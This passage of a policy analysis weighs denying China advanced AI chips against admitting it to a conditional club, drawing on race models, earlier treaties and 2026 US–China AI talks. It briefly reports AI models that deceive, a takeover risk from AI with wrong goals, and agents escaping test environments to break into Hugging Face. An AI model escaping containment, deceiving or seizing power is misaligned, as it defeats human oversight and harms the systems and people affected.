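The leader slows down because it expects the follower to stop racing once it catches up. If the follower would race forever, the same slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader and immediate racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races, though the margin is small. Against a rival that never stops, a brief slowdown is the better choice only when the hazard is above the upper limit. A denial club can supply the lead, but someone still has to persuade China to slow down when it catches up.

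The model gives both firms the same top speed, so it does not include chip controls. Controls strong enough to hold the follower below the speed of safety would let the leader stay at that speed indefinitely without losing its lead. That would be a strong argument for denying China chips, but only if the controls slowed its progress year after year, since a single delay of a few months would eventually run out.

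*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which neither side has a reason to wait. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts everyone, whoever causes it. A firm that holds back therefore loses the prize and may still suffer the catastrophe if its rival goes ahead. In this model, a greater risk of catastrophe does not deter the race and even widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy systems at an expected loss.

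The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes largely from how much second place is worth. In their model, both firms keep earning while they pace. A club can make second place more valuable by giving the runner-up a secure share of the benefits, as O'Keefe proposes in Chips for Peace. The entente strategy makes it less valuable by seeking military superiority and isolating the loser, at least until the loser accepts the winners' terms. If Chinese leaders believe that second place means submission, warning them about the danger may not slow them down.

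### How much safety can a lead buy?

In Amodei's example, six months of safety work would cut a two-year lead to 18 months. The actual lead averages seven months, so the same work would cut it to one month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from current models, which can already deceive and launch cyberattacks, whereas the models of 2023 were too weak to teach them much about such behaviour.

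A slowdown of a year or two would outlast the present lead if China did not slow down too. Amodei's plan therefore starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and includes an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. By his numbers, denial can provide enough of a lead to begin the slowdown but probably not to complete it.

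Parrack offers a way round this limit. Parrack sees computing power as the American advantage that matters and puts it at nine to one (Gomes's figures imply about five to one). A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, since ideas do not increase in proportion to experiments. By the same figures, the American laboratory could keep its lead constant by using about 30 percent of its compute to match the Chinese laboratory's speed, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

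This is a better argument for chip controls than the argument about months, because a leader that slows down in this way does not use up its lead. Parrack adds that slowing down may sacrifice little in any case, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The argument fails if China obtains the chips, if it can pool its compute while American companies cannot, or if it can steal the results. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if spies or copied answers can transfer most of it overnight, and thinks the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state.

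Abiri (2025) objects more broadly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed soon loses its advantage while the danger remains. That is a good argument against denying China chips while deregulating at home, which is close to what many members of Pax Silica have endorsed. It does not apply to a government that denies China chips and tightens its own rules, and it may even support that policy, since such a government would not be giving up safety for speed.

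AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models, the United States would lose less of its lead by waiting than China's current lag implies. It could only find out whether this is true by slowing down.

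There is a little evidence that developers use their lead to slow down. OpenAI's pause in some training and Anthropic's two-month delay, both in late 2026, would fit within a seven-month lag. Neither shows that the company would have hurried if China had been closer behind.

### Is denial the same as racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against the interests of every country, including the likely winner. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and list five ways in which a race could lead to one:

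- AI with the wrong goals takes power
- a person or group uses obedient AI to dominate others
- a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions leads to a general collapse
- competition pushes people to hand over control bit by bit

These dangers depend on different assumptions, so dismissing the first doesn't rule out the others. Winning the race may also bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, because building AGI first might not let a country dominate the rest. Cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could provide most of the benefits at much lower risk.

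They disagree with the supporters of racing partly about how each outcome should be scored. In the supporters' model, each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing scores higher whatever the other country does. But suppose that any race, even by one country, adds enough danger to lower both scores by 2. If the other country holds back, holding back then scores 3 and racing 2. If the other country races, holding back scores −2 and racing 0. Each country therefore does best by copying the other.

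(The numbers are illustrative, but the result resembles Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where both racing and pacing can last.) It also explains why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. They find that certainty implausible and stress that a country can influence what its opponent does.

The strongest reply is that denial need not involve racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count both refusing to slow your own development and trying to slow your rival's as parts of racing, but Amodei separates the two. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and that export controls widen the gap without leaving less time to be careful. A government that imposed export controls and then slowed its own companies would avoid most of the dangers on the list, though not the danger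 of war.

The reply is sound in theory, but Beijing has to judge American intentions from outside. It sees chip controls, a president who says that whoever wins AI wins, and voluntary safety tests, so it can't easily tell whether the United States is leading carefully or racing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so a Chinese reader has a commercial explanation for Amodei's advice.

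*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu wrote that if he held up his own company's training, other companies' models would develop anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also said that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply. Liu is one engineer and was writing about companies in general, so his post is weak evidence about Chinese policy. But Americans who say that China leaves them no choice reason the same way.

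Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, denying China chips risks provoking a race that might not otherwise happen, but if China is already racing, including it would supply chips for that effort.

### When China gets there anyway

Unless denial lasts indefinitely, both countries eventually build dangerous systems, and the world has to survive both. Some invented figures show how this changes the comparison, on the assumption that accidents in the two countries are independent.

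| Case | Chance that American AI causes a catastrophe | Chance that Chinese AI does | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No club | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Denial, and China is as careful as before | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Denial, and China cuts corners | 5% | 16% | 20% |
| Conditional club, and China complies | 7% | 7% | 13.5% |
| Conditional club, and China cheats | 7% | 15% | 21% |

Halving the American risk helps a good deal, but the benefit disappears if the Chinese risk rises from 10 percent to about 15 percent. The conditional club depends just as heavily on compliance, because a China that cheats and has better chips could be more dangerous than an excluded one.

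The figures are based on the assumption that the second system is no easier to survive than the first. That is too pessimistic if the leader uses its time to build defences, but about right for a danger that defenders can do little about in a year. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think some biological weapons are such a danger, because they seem much easier to make than to defend against.

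If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that could help terrorists, they can use it without owning a data centre. Denial can delay the release by delaying the model, but it does not influence the company's decision to publish. A conditional club could require Chinese companies to keep such weights private. It would have to impose the same rule on American and European companies, because terrorists could use their published weights just as easily.

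Denial is the stronger policy when the concern is how the Chinese state itself would use AI, which safety testing does not address. Supporters of denial can reasonably accept a somewhat greater risk of accidents to reduce the risk of harmful use by the state. How much more risk they can accept depends on how they expect each government to use AI superiority, which the race models do not cover.

### Sabotage and war

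A country that fears losing the AI race can also try to stop the country that is winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher describe a closely related "threat of sabotage", in which each power keeps its AI development slow because it knows that rivals would otherwise interfere. The threat may be enough to slow development without any actual attack.

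The threat of sabotage could restrain both countries without a club, but only if laboratories are secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models yet exposed enough for a rival government to see their work and damage it. Progress also has to depend on large, visible computing clusters, because a rival would not know when to act if a laboratory could make a decisive advance on a few hidden chips.

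The decision to attack can be written as a simple comparison. A government has reason to strike if

chance that the rival is about to gain decisive superiority × chance that a strike prevents it × loss if the rival succeeds > cost of the strike and the retaliation

Suppose defeat in the AI race would do a government 100 units of damage, a strike on its rival has a 50 percent chance of preventing defeat, and retaliation would do 30 units of damage. If the government sees a 20 percent chance of imminent defeat, a strike would prevent an expected 10 units of damage, less than retaliation would cause, so it holds back. At 80 percent, a strike would prevent 40, so it attacks. Early in a race, governments have more reason to hold back, but that can change quickly if one side's AI starts to improve itself.

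Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubting that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly pulling far ahead. Even a mistaken fear could be enough, since AI is harder to count than missiles and each side may misjudge the balance. An army that fears for its nuclear deterrent may also become quicker to fire.

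Denial leaves China weaker and so perhaps less willing to fight. But if it works, China can expect its position to get worse, which is a classic reason to fight sooner. Cutting China off from Taiwanese chips also makes the risk of war over Taiwan more serious, because China would no longer have that supply to lose. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

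Admitting China lowers the danger if inspectors can assure each government that the other is not about to pull far ahead, but raises it if they find the opposite. Selling chips to China could also make Washington fear being overtaken. A conditional club would be safest if it limited how fast any member could advance, so that neither side had to interpret sudden progress by the other.

Barnett and Scher rated the risks of four possible futures. They gave an American national project to dominate AI a high risk of loss of control and war, but a low risk of misuse because it would keep powerful models in few hands. They rated an internationally agreed halt low on all three risks. These ratings are the judgements of researchers who favour a halt, and neither future is quite the kind of club compared here. Still, the ratings fit most of the reasoning above, which found that exclusion does best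 at preventing the spread of dangerous models and worst at preventing war.

| Risk | A denial club helps if | A conditional club helps if | Which has the better case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Controls slow China every year, and American law makes companies use the lead for safety | Rules limit speed, and each side can detect cheating within months | Conditional, if inspection works; otherwise denial with strict rules at home |
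| Unsafe development outside the club | Defenders use the delay, and China does not cut corners to catch up | China follows the rules it accepts | Conditional, unless China is likely to cheat |
| Spread to third parties | Chinese open-weight models are the main source, and a delay is long enough to prepare | The rules cover the release of weights in every member country | Denial for a short delay; conditional for lasting control |
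| War | A weaker China is easier to deter and does not strike before it falls further behind | Inspection reassures both governments, and chip sales do not alarm Washington | Conditional, if neither side can break away suddenly |

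## What happened when earlier international regimes admitted China or kept it out?

The race models cannot predict how China would behave inside or outside a club, but its record in earlier regimes gives some indication. China joined the ozone treaty in 1991, the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime kept it out, and since 2011 American law has barred NASA from most cooperation with China.

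### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, sprays and insulating foam. It works much like Nordhaus's climate club. From 1990 members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, which the OECD described as a novel use of trade restrictions. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was following the rules, so the penalty depended on conduct.

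China stayed out of the original Montreal Protocol, which offered developing countries extra time to comply but little money. In 1990 the members added a Multilateral Fund to help pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund began work on 1 January 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, and China joined the treaty that June. Access to the fund was a major reason, according to *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the fund and the transfer of replacement technology with much of the treaty's success.

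At first the fund paid for one project at a time, so one factory could convert while others expanded. Later it paid for whole industries to meet a target. *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries* found that the later approach changed the behaviour of companies and officials far more, and that China met its first limit, a freeze in 1999, on time.

Members of the Montreal Protocol reported that they had ended CFC production by 2010. But by 2013 the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, was falling more slowly in the atmosphere than it should have been. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the problem to eastern China. They took air samples at one station in South Korea and one in Japan, and used wind models to work out where the polluted air had come from.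 Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because too few stations were near other possible sources.

| Period | Worldwide emissions of CFC-11 | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
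| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

*Thousands of tonnes a year, from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). NOAA is the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere.*

In August 2018 a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the Guardian that China was determined to find and stop any illegal production (Feng, *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*). The authorities closed some illegal factories, according to The Conversation (2019). By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, and the other members had not cut off any trade.

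Exposure probably helped but may not explain the whole fall. NOAA dates the drop in Chinese production to 2017 and 2018, and scientists first announced the problem in 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the announcement. Some of the gas from those years has not yet escaped. Foam and other products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, more than ten times the extra amount that had been leaking each year.

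Carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, is still a concern. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* measured emissions of 7,600 tonnes a year. Factories may still use it to make other chemicals, so these emissions do not prove that anyone has resumed making CFCs.

### Nuclear and missile exports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are informal groups of governments that agree on what nuclear and missile technology not to sell. China approached both in early 2004, but only the NSG admitted it.

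China had a poor record on nuclear proliferation. In the early 1980s it gave Pakistan weapon-grade uranium and a complete, tested design for a nuclear weapon, according to *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”* (Lincy, 2021). In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state-owned company shipped 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges to a Pakistani laboratory that international inspectors could not visit.

The United States could reward China with nuclear trade. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but American companies could not export under it until the president certified that China was helping to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which did not happen until January 1998. In the meantime, China promised to stop helping uninspected nuclear sites and adopted export controls. *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Wolf, 2004), testimony by the American official then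 in charge of non-proliferation, describes how a US negotiator suggested that China use the NSG's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Chinese officials said they could not just copy others, but their list came out the same "right down to the indentations."

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) may sell reactors only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. Pakistan does not open all of its sites. In 1995 Washington asked China to join either the NSG or a looser group without this rule, and China chose the looser group because it was building Pakistan a reactor at Chashma. China applied to the NSG in January 2004 and promised to follow its guidelines. The NSG lets new members complete contracts they signed before joining, and China agreed to build a second reactor at Chashma on 4 May, three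 weeks before the group approved its entry.

Several members of Congress objected, and the committee chairman, Henry Hyde, called China one of the "principal sinners" in spreading weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*. Wolf replied that China would be easier to influence once it was in the group. Russia had caused difficulties there to protect its nuclear sales to India, but Wolf did not expect China to do the same, because supply relationships were "not an issue for China."

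That forecast was wrong. Hibbs (2011) writes in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that, according to people who were present when China joined, it told the other members it would sell Pakistan no power reactors after the first two. By 2010 it was preparing to build two more. A Chinese spokesperson said a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered the new reactors, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. The other 45 members could not agree on a response. In 2008 the United States had persuaded the group to exempt India, which like Pakistan has nuclear weapons and uninspected sites. Hibbs thinks this changed China's and Pakistan's view of what was allowed.

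China has since built two reactors at Karachi and begun a fifth at Chashma under a $4.8 billion contract from 2023. Engineers installed the fifth Chashma reactor's inner dome on 10 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026). China has now built or begun five reactors beyond the two that Washington accepts as consistent with China's commitments. Inspectors can visit all of them, so China is not openly helping Pakistan make bombs, but Lincy argues that the reactors help indirectly by letting Pakistan use more of its own uninspected facilities for weapons.

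China also made promises about missiles before it adopted export rules. In November 2000 it pledged not to help any country develop a ballistic missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to the Danish research institute DIIS. Less than a year later, after a Chinese company had sent missile technology to Pakistan, the United States imposed sanctions that blocked satellite exports to China for two years (Congressional Research Service, 2005). In August 2002 China adopted export rules that mirrored those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

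The 34 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime failed to agree on China's admission in October 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* quotes an American official as saying, "They're not there yet." The members did not discuss China's admission a year later, and NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, last updated in April 2026, lists the application as still under review.

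| | Nuclear exports (inside the NSG) | Missile exports (outside the MTCR) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on paper | Close to the group's by 1998 | Close to the group's by 2002 |
| State-owned companies | Stopped supplying bomb material without inspections, but sold Pakistan reactors | Mostly stopped selling complete missiles, but sold large armed drones |
| Private traders | Washington penalised a company in March 2025 over Pakistan's uninspected nuclear work | Repeated American sanctions since 2023, mainly over parts for Iran and Pakistan |

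The private trade in missile parts is the bigger continuing problem. In April 2026 the State Department said entities in China were Iran's main source for a range of ballistic missile equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). The report also quotes a former American official, who said that after 20 years of too little effort to stop such trade, "over time it becomes a choice."

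The table doesn't show that membership improved China's conduct, because members admitted China to the group where its record was already better. That better record was partly a reason for admission rather than a result of it. Missile exports are also easier to hide than reactors, because the parts are small and many have civilian uses. The largest improvements in both fields came before 2004, while China still wanted something from the United States. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* called this a "bargain-embedded approach", in which China kept to the rules narrowly and for tactical reasons. China agreed to build the second Chashma reactor while its NSG application was pending, and Chinese companies sold missile technology to Iran while its MTCR application was pending.

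### The World Trade Organization

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation and on stricter terms than most members. It gave up export taxes on all but 84 products. For twelve years, other members could limit surges of Chinese goods under a looser test than they applied to each other. They could also treat China as a non-market economy when setting anti-dumping duties (tariffs on goods sold abroad too cheaply), which usually made the duties higher. Members reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, and a final time in the tenth.

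China largely kept the promises that were easy to measure. Its average tariff fell from about 15 percent in 2001 to under 10 percent in 2010. When it lost a WTO case, it usually changed the rule, though slowly. In 2010 it cut its export quotas for rare earths by about 40 percent. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in March 2012 and won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas and export taxes in the first half of 2015. WTO rulings are not retroactive, so China faced no penalty for the years the quotas had been in force. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports again, this time through licences it justified on national security grounds.

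The bigger dispute is about subsidies, state-owned companies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, because the terms on these were vaguer. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on terms that had failed to produce an open, market-oriented economy. Five months later the Chinese government published a white paper saying it had kept its promises.

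China has complaints too. It argues that other WTO members' right to treat it as a non-market economy expired in December 2016, which Washington and Brussels deny. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's highest court, which could not hear the case because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges.

### Space

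In April 2011 Congress forbade NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically allowed it. Congress has kept the ban since, with an exception for activities that NASA certifies will not transfer sensitive technology. China launched the core of its own space station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed the station in late 2022.

China approved its Tiangong space station before the American ban, so the station does not show that exclusion backfires, although people often cite it as proof. Chinese leaders approved a three-step plan for human spaceflight, ending in a station, in September 1992. The government approved the station itself in September 2010, seven months before the ban. China launched its first small test laboratory five months after the ban, much too soon for the ban to have prompted it.

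The ban came before Tiangong but did not cause it, and there is also little sign that it sped up the work. Planners had aimed to finish around 2020 but finished about two years late, partly because a heavy rocket failed in 2017.

The United States and its partners never brought China into the International Space Station, and this longer exclusion may have mattered more. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* describes supporters of admitting China who thought that membership in the station partnership and the missile regime would give Washington more knowledge of Chinese space and missile work and more influence over it. If China had been able to send astronauts to the international station, some of its officials might have questioned the cost of building a Chinese one. But China planned its own station before it had any partnership to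 join, so exclusion at most removed a reason to drop the plan.

Restrictions on satellites had a clearer effect. After the United States tightened its export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space built satellites without restricted American parts. Chinese rockets could launch these satellites, so China kept some of its foreign customers, while American companies lost sales.

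### How far the cases carry over to AI

Five cases cannot establish a rule, especially when people choose them because they are well known. Other cases would give a different impression. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, which favours inclusion. China is also a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling against it. Even if inclusion made no difference, five cases would all point the same way one time in sixteen by chance, and these five don't. They can still show how particular arrangements worked, and whether AI has the features that made them work.

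| Case | What outsiders can check | Military value | Substitutes for what members withhold | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Emissions, from other countries | Almost none | Replacement chemicals | Many chemical companies |
| Nuclear exports | Reactors, but not small parts | High | China's own reactors | A few countries |
| Missile exports | Complete missiles, but few parts | Very high | China's own missiles and parts | Many companies and traders |
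| Trade | Tariffs, but subsidies only poorly | Mostly indirect | Other markets | Nearly every country |
| Space station | The station itself | Some | A Chinese station | A few countries |
| Frontier AI | Published models and large sites; training only with access | Very high | Weaker, scarcer Chinese chips; free open-weight models | Few for the best chips, more for models |

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case but the least applicable to AI. By the earlier formula for when joining is worthwhile, the treaty was attractive because the Multilateral Fund paid much of the cost of following the rules and monitoring posed almost no security risk. Air samples taken in South Korea reveal little of military value. With AI, no monitoring station abroad can detect what a Chinese data centre is computing, and no harmless substitute for a powerful model has the same military uses.

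The ozone case is even less reassuring because about five years passed between the first excess emissions and the public warning. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, since NOAA expects the breach to raise ozone-destroying chlorine by less than 2.5 percent. But at the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would double about 17 times in five years. The way the fund paid is still relevant to AI. A club that rewarded a Chinese company for testing one model could leave the company's other models untested, so rewards should depend on a whole company or country meeting the rules.

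The 1985 US-China nuclear agreement is the closest precedent for a conditional club, closer than the NSG itself. Washington withheld a valuable technology for over twelve years and specified the conduct it wanted, and China changed much of that conduct before the exports began. China did so even though it could buy reactors from France, whereas no other country offers a good substitute for the best American-designed chips. This suggests that conditions can work even when the goods have military uses.

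The comparison has two problems. First, China already had nuclear weapons, so American reactors gave it little new military power, whereas AI chips could give it the capability Washington fears. Second, Lincy told a congressional commission that Chinese state-owned companies had misused advanced American nuclear technology, and that the Energy Department saw a risk of military diversion. A club that sold chips to China should expect some of them to reach the army, even if the contract forbids it.

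The NSG is a better guide to what goes wrong after a country joins. It decides by consensus, so it could not punish a member that disputed its rules, and the India exemption gave China an argument for an exception of its own. An AI club that excused an ally's unsafe model would give China the same argument. The NSG also exempted contracts signed before a member joined. If an AI club did that, a company could publish dangerous weights in the weeks before its country joined, and nobody could recall them. Setting the cutoff at the date of application would prevent this, and would have ruled out the second Chashma reactor.

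An AI club that supplied chips would have one advantage over the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Once China joined the NSG, the other governments had little left to offer it. Chips go out of date within a few years, so members of an AI club could make access to each new generation depend on the buyer's recent conduct.

The missile case is a reason not to rely on the state's promises alone. Beijing copied the rules but did too little to catch private traders, and in 2005 it still depended mainly on foreign intelligence to find illegal sales, according to the Arms Control Association. Illegal foam makers evaded the Chinese authorities in much the same way. In AI, the equivalent would be a small developer that rents chips through a reseller and registers nothing, so a club would have to judge how well China enforced its rules as well as what the rules were. Long exclusion also weakens the incentive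 to enforce, because an application that has been pending for 22 years gives Chinese officials little reason to think that better enforcement would get them in.

After joining the WTO, China cut tariffs that anyone could look up, but argued for two decades about duties that nobody had defined well. This suggests that an AI agreement should use rules like "publish test results by launch", which is as easy to check as a tariff, rather than "take adequate care", which is as vague as a ban on unfair subsidies. The WTO's courts are too slow to be a model for AI. The rare earth case took about three years from complaint to compliance, while the average gap between Chinese and American models is seven months.

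Tiangong, finally, is weak evidence that China will overcome chip controls. China needed only one station, it had the rockets, and the station did not have to be better than the international one. Chinese chipmakers have to produce millions of chips and keep up with Nvidia without the best lithography machines. The satellite episode is more relevant because it shows that customers look for other suppliers when a single country restricts its exports. Buyers of advanced chips would find few other suppliers as long as the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments keep similar limits.

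Even under the space ban, the two countries have had some contact about safety. In 2021 NASA exchanged data with China's space agency to keep their spacecraft from colliding in orbit around Mars. In 2025, according to a NASA official, the Chinese agency warned NASA of a possible satellite collision for the first time and offered to move its own satellite. A denial club could allow similar contact by exempting warnings about AI accidents from its rules.

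## Would the United States and its allies admit China?

The United States has already agreed with China to exchange warnings about serious AI incidents. By early December 2026 it had also agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and, by its own account, to an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. It had not offered China any chips in return for safer AI.

### What the two governments agreed

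American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to start them. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The two leaders did not agree on a way to verify it, which would require showing an outsider how a nuclear command system works.

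President Trump met Xi three times in 2026. After the first summit, in Beijing in May, the White House announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure whether the new channels for consultation would achieve much.

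The United States and China agreed on definite terms in September. Their officials held a first AI dialogue during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the visit, both governments published almost the same two promises, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. They established a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

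The two governments' announcements differ in small ways. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but China's State Council kept writing "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council "in" November. Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

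China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum concerns military crises in general.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the incident channel, said he expected the two sides to use the next dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

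Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's foreign ministry recorded both leaders' calls for cooperation but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). No result of a separate session planned for November is publicly known. Officials may have met privately or missed the date.

| Meeting | Result for AI | What it rests on |
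|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of complaints and views | Separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' published accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New channels for consultation | General announcements |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue on risks; channel for incidents | Nearly identical published texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's description |
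| Dialogue planned for November 2026 | Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's forecast; no published result |

### How much the promises cover

Bessent announced the military understanding on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting and worded it in several ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

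Those are very different rules. Suppose a general approves an attack by 500 drones and software then picks every target. The second version permits this because a human launched the operation, but the first does not, because software made 500 decisions to fire without a person. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement covers much less, but it is clear which decision it is about, and China has published it too.

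The incident channel has a similar gap. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, Washington could have treated it as a dispute between two companies, while Beijing would have wanted to know whether the agents could reach Chinese servers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". But the leaders who used that line had early-warning radar to detect missiles, whereas a government depends on the company that caused an AI accident to report it. California's law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A fast-moving cyberattack could be over by then.

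### Safety talks and denial in the same week

The Shenzhen meeting took place in the middle of an unusually active week for denial:

- **15 November:** ten governments signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration.
- **16 November:** the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.
- **19 November:** that rule took effect, Trump spoke against AI regulation to Asia-Pacific leaders, and he met Xi.
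- **20 November:** Bessent announced the military understanding and said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

Reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed in his speech. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strict safety law at home as well as abroad, while opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out only international rules. "Globalist" seems more likely, since his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected "a globalist scheme of control" in September. Trump also said that the technology had "some bad elements"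 that needed careful management.

Talking about safety is consistent with tightening chip controls, because no promise so far restricts the controls. A warning that a model has escaped does not help China train a better one, and a rule about launching military operations does not oblige any company to slow down. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

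This amounts to denial with an exemption for emergencies, much like the collision warnings that NASA exchanges with China's space agency. It lowers the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but like any form of denial, it gives China no reason to test its models more carefully.

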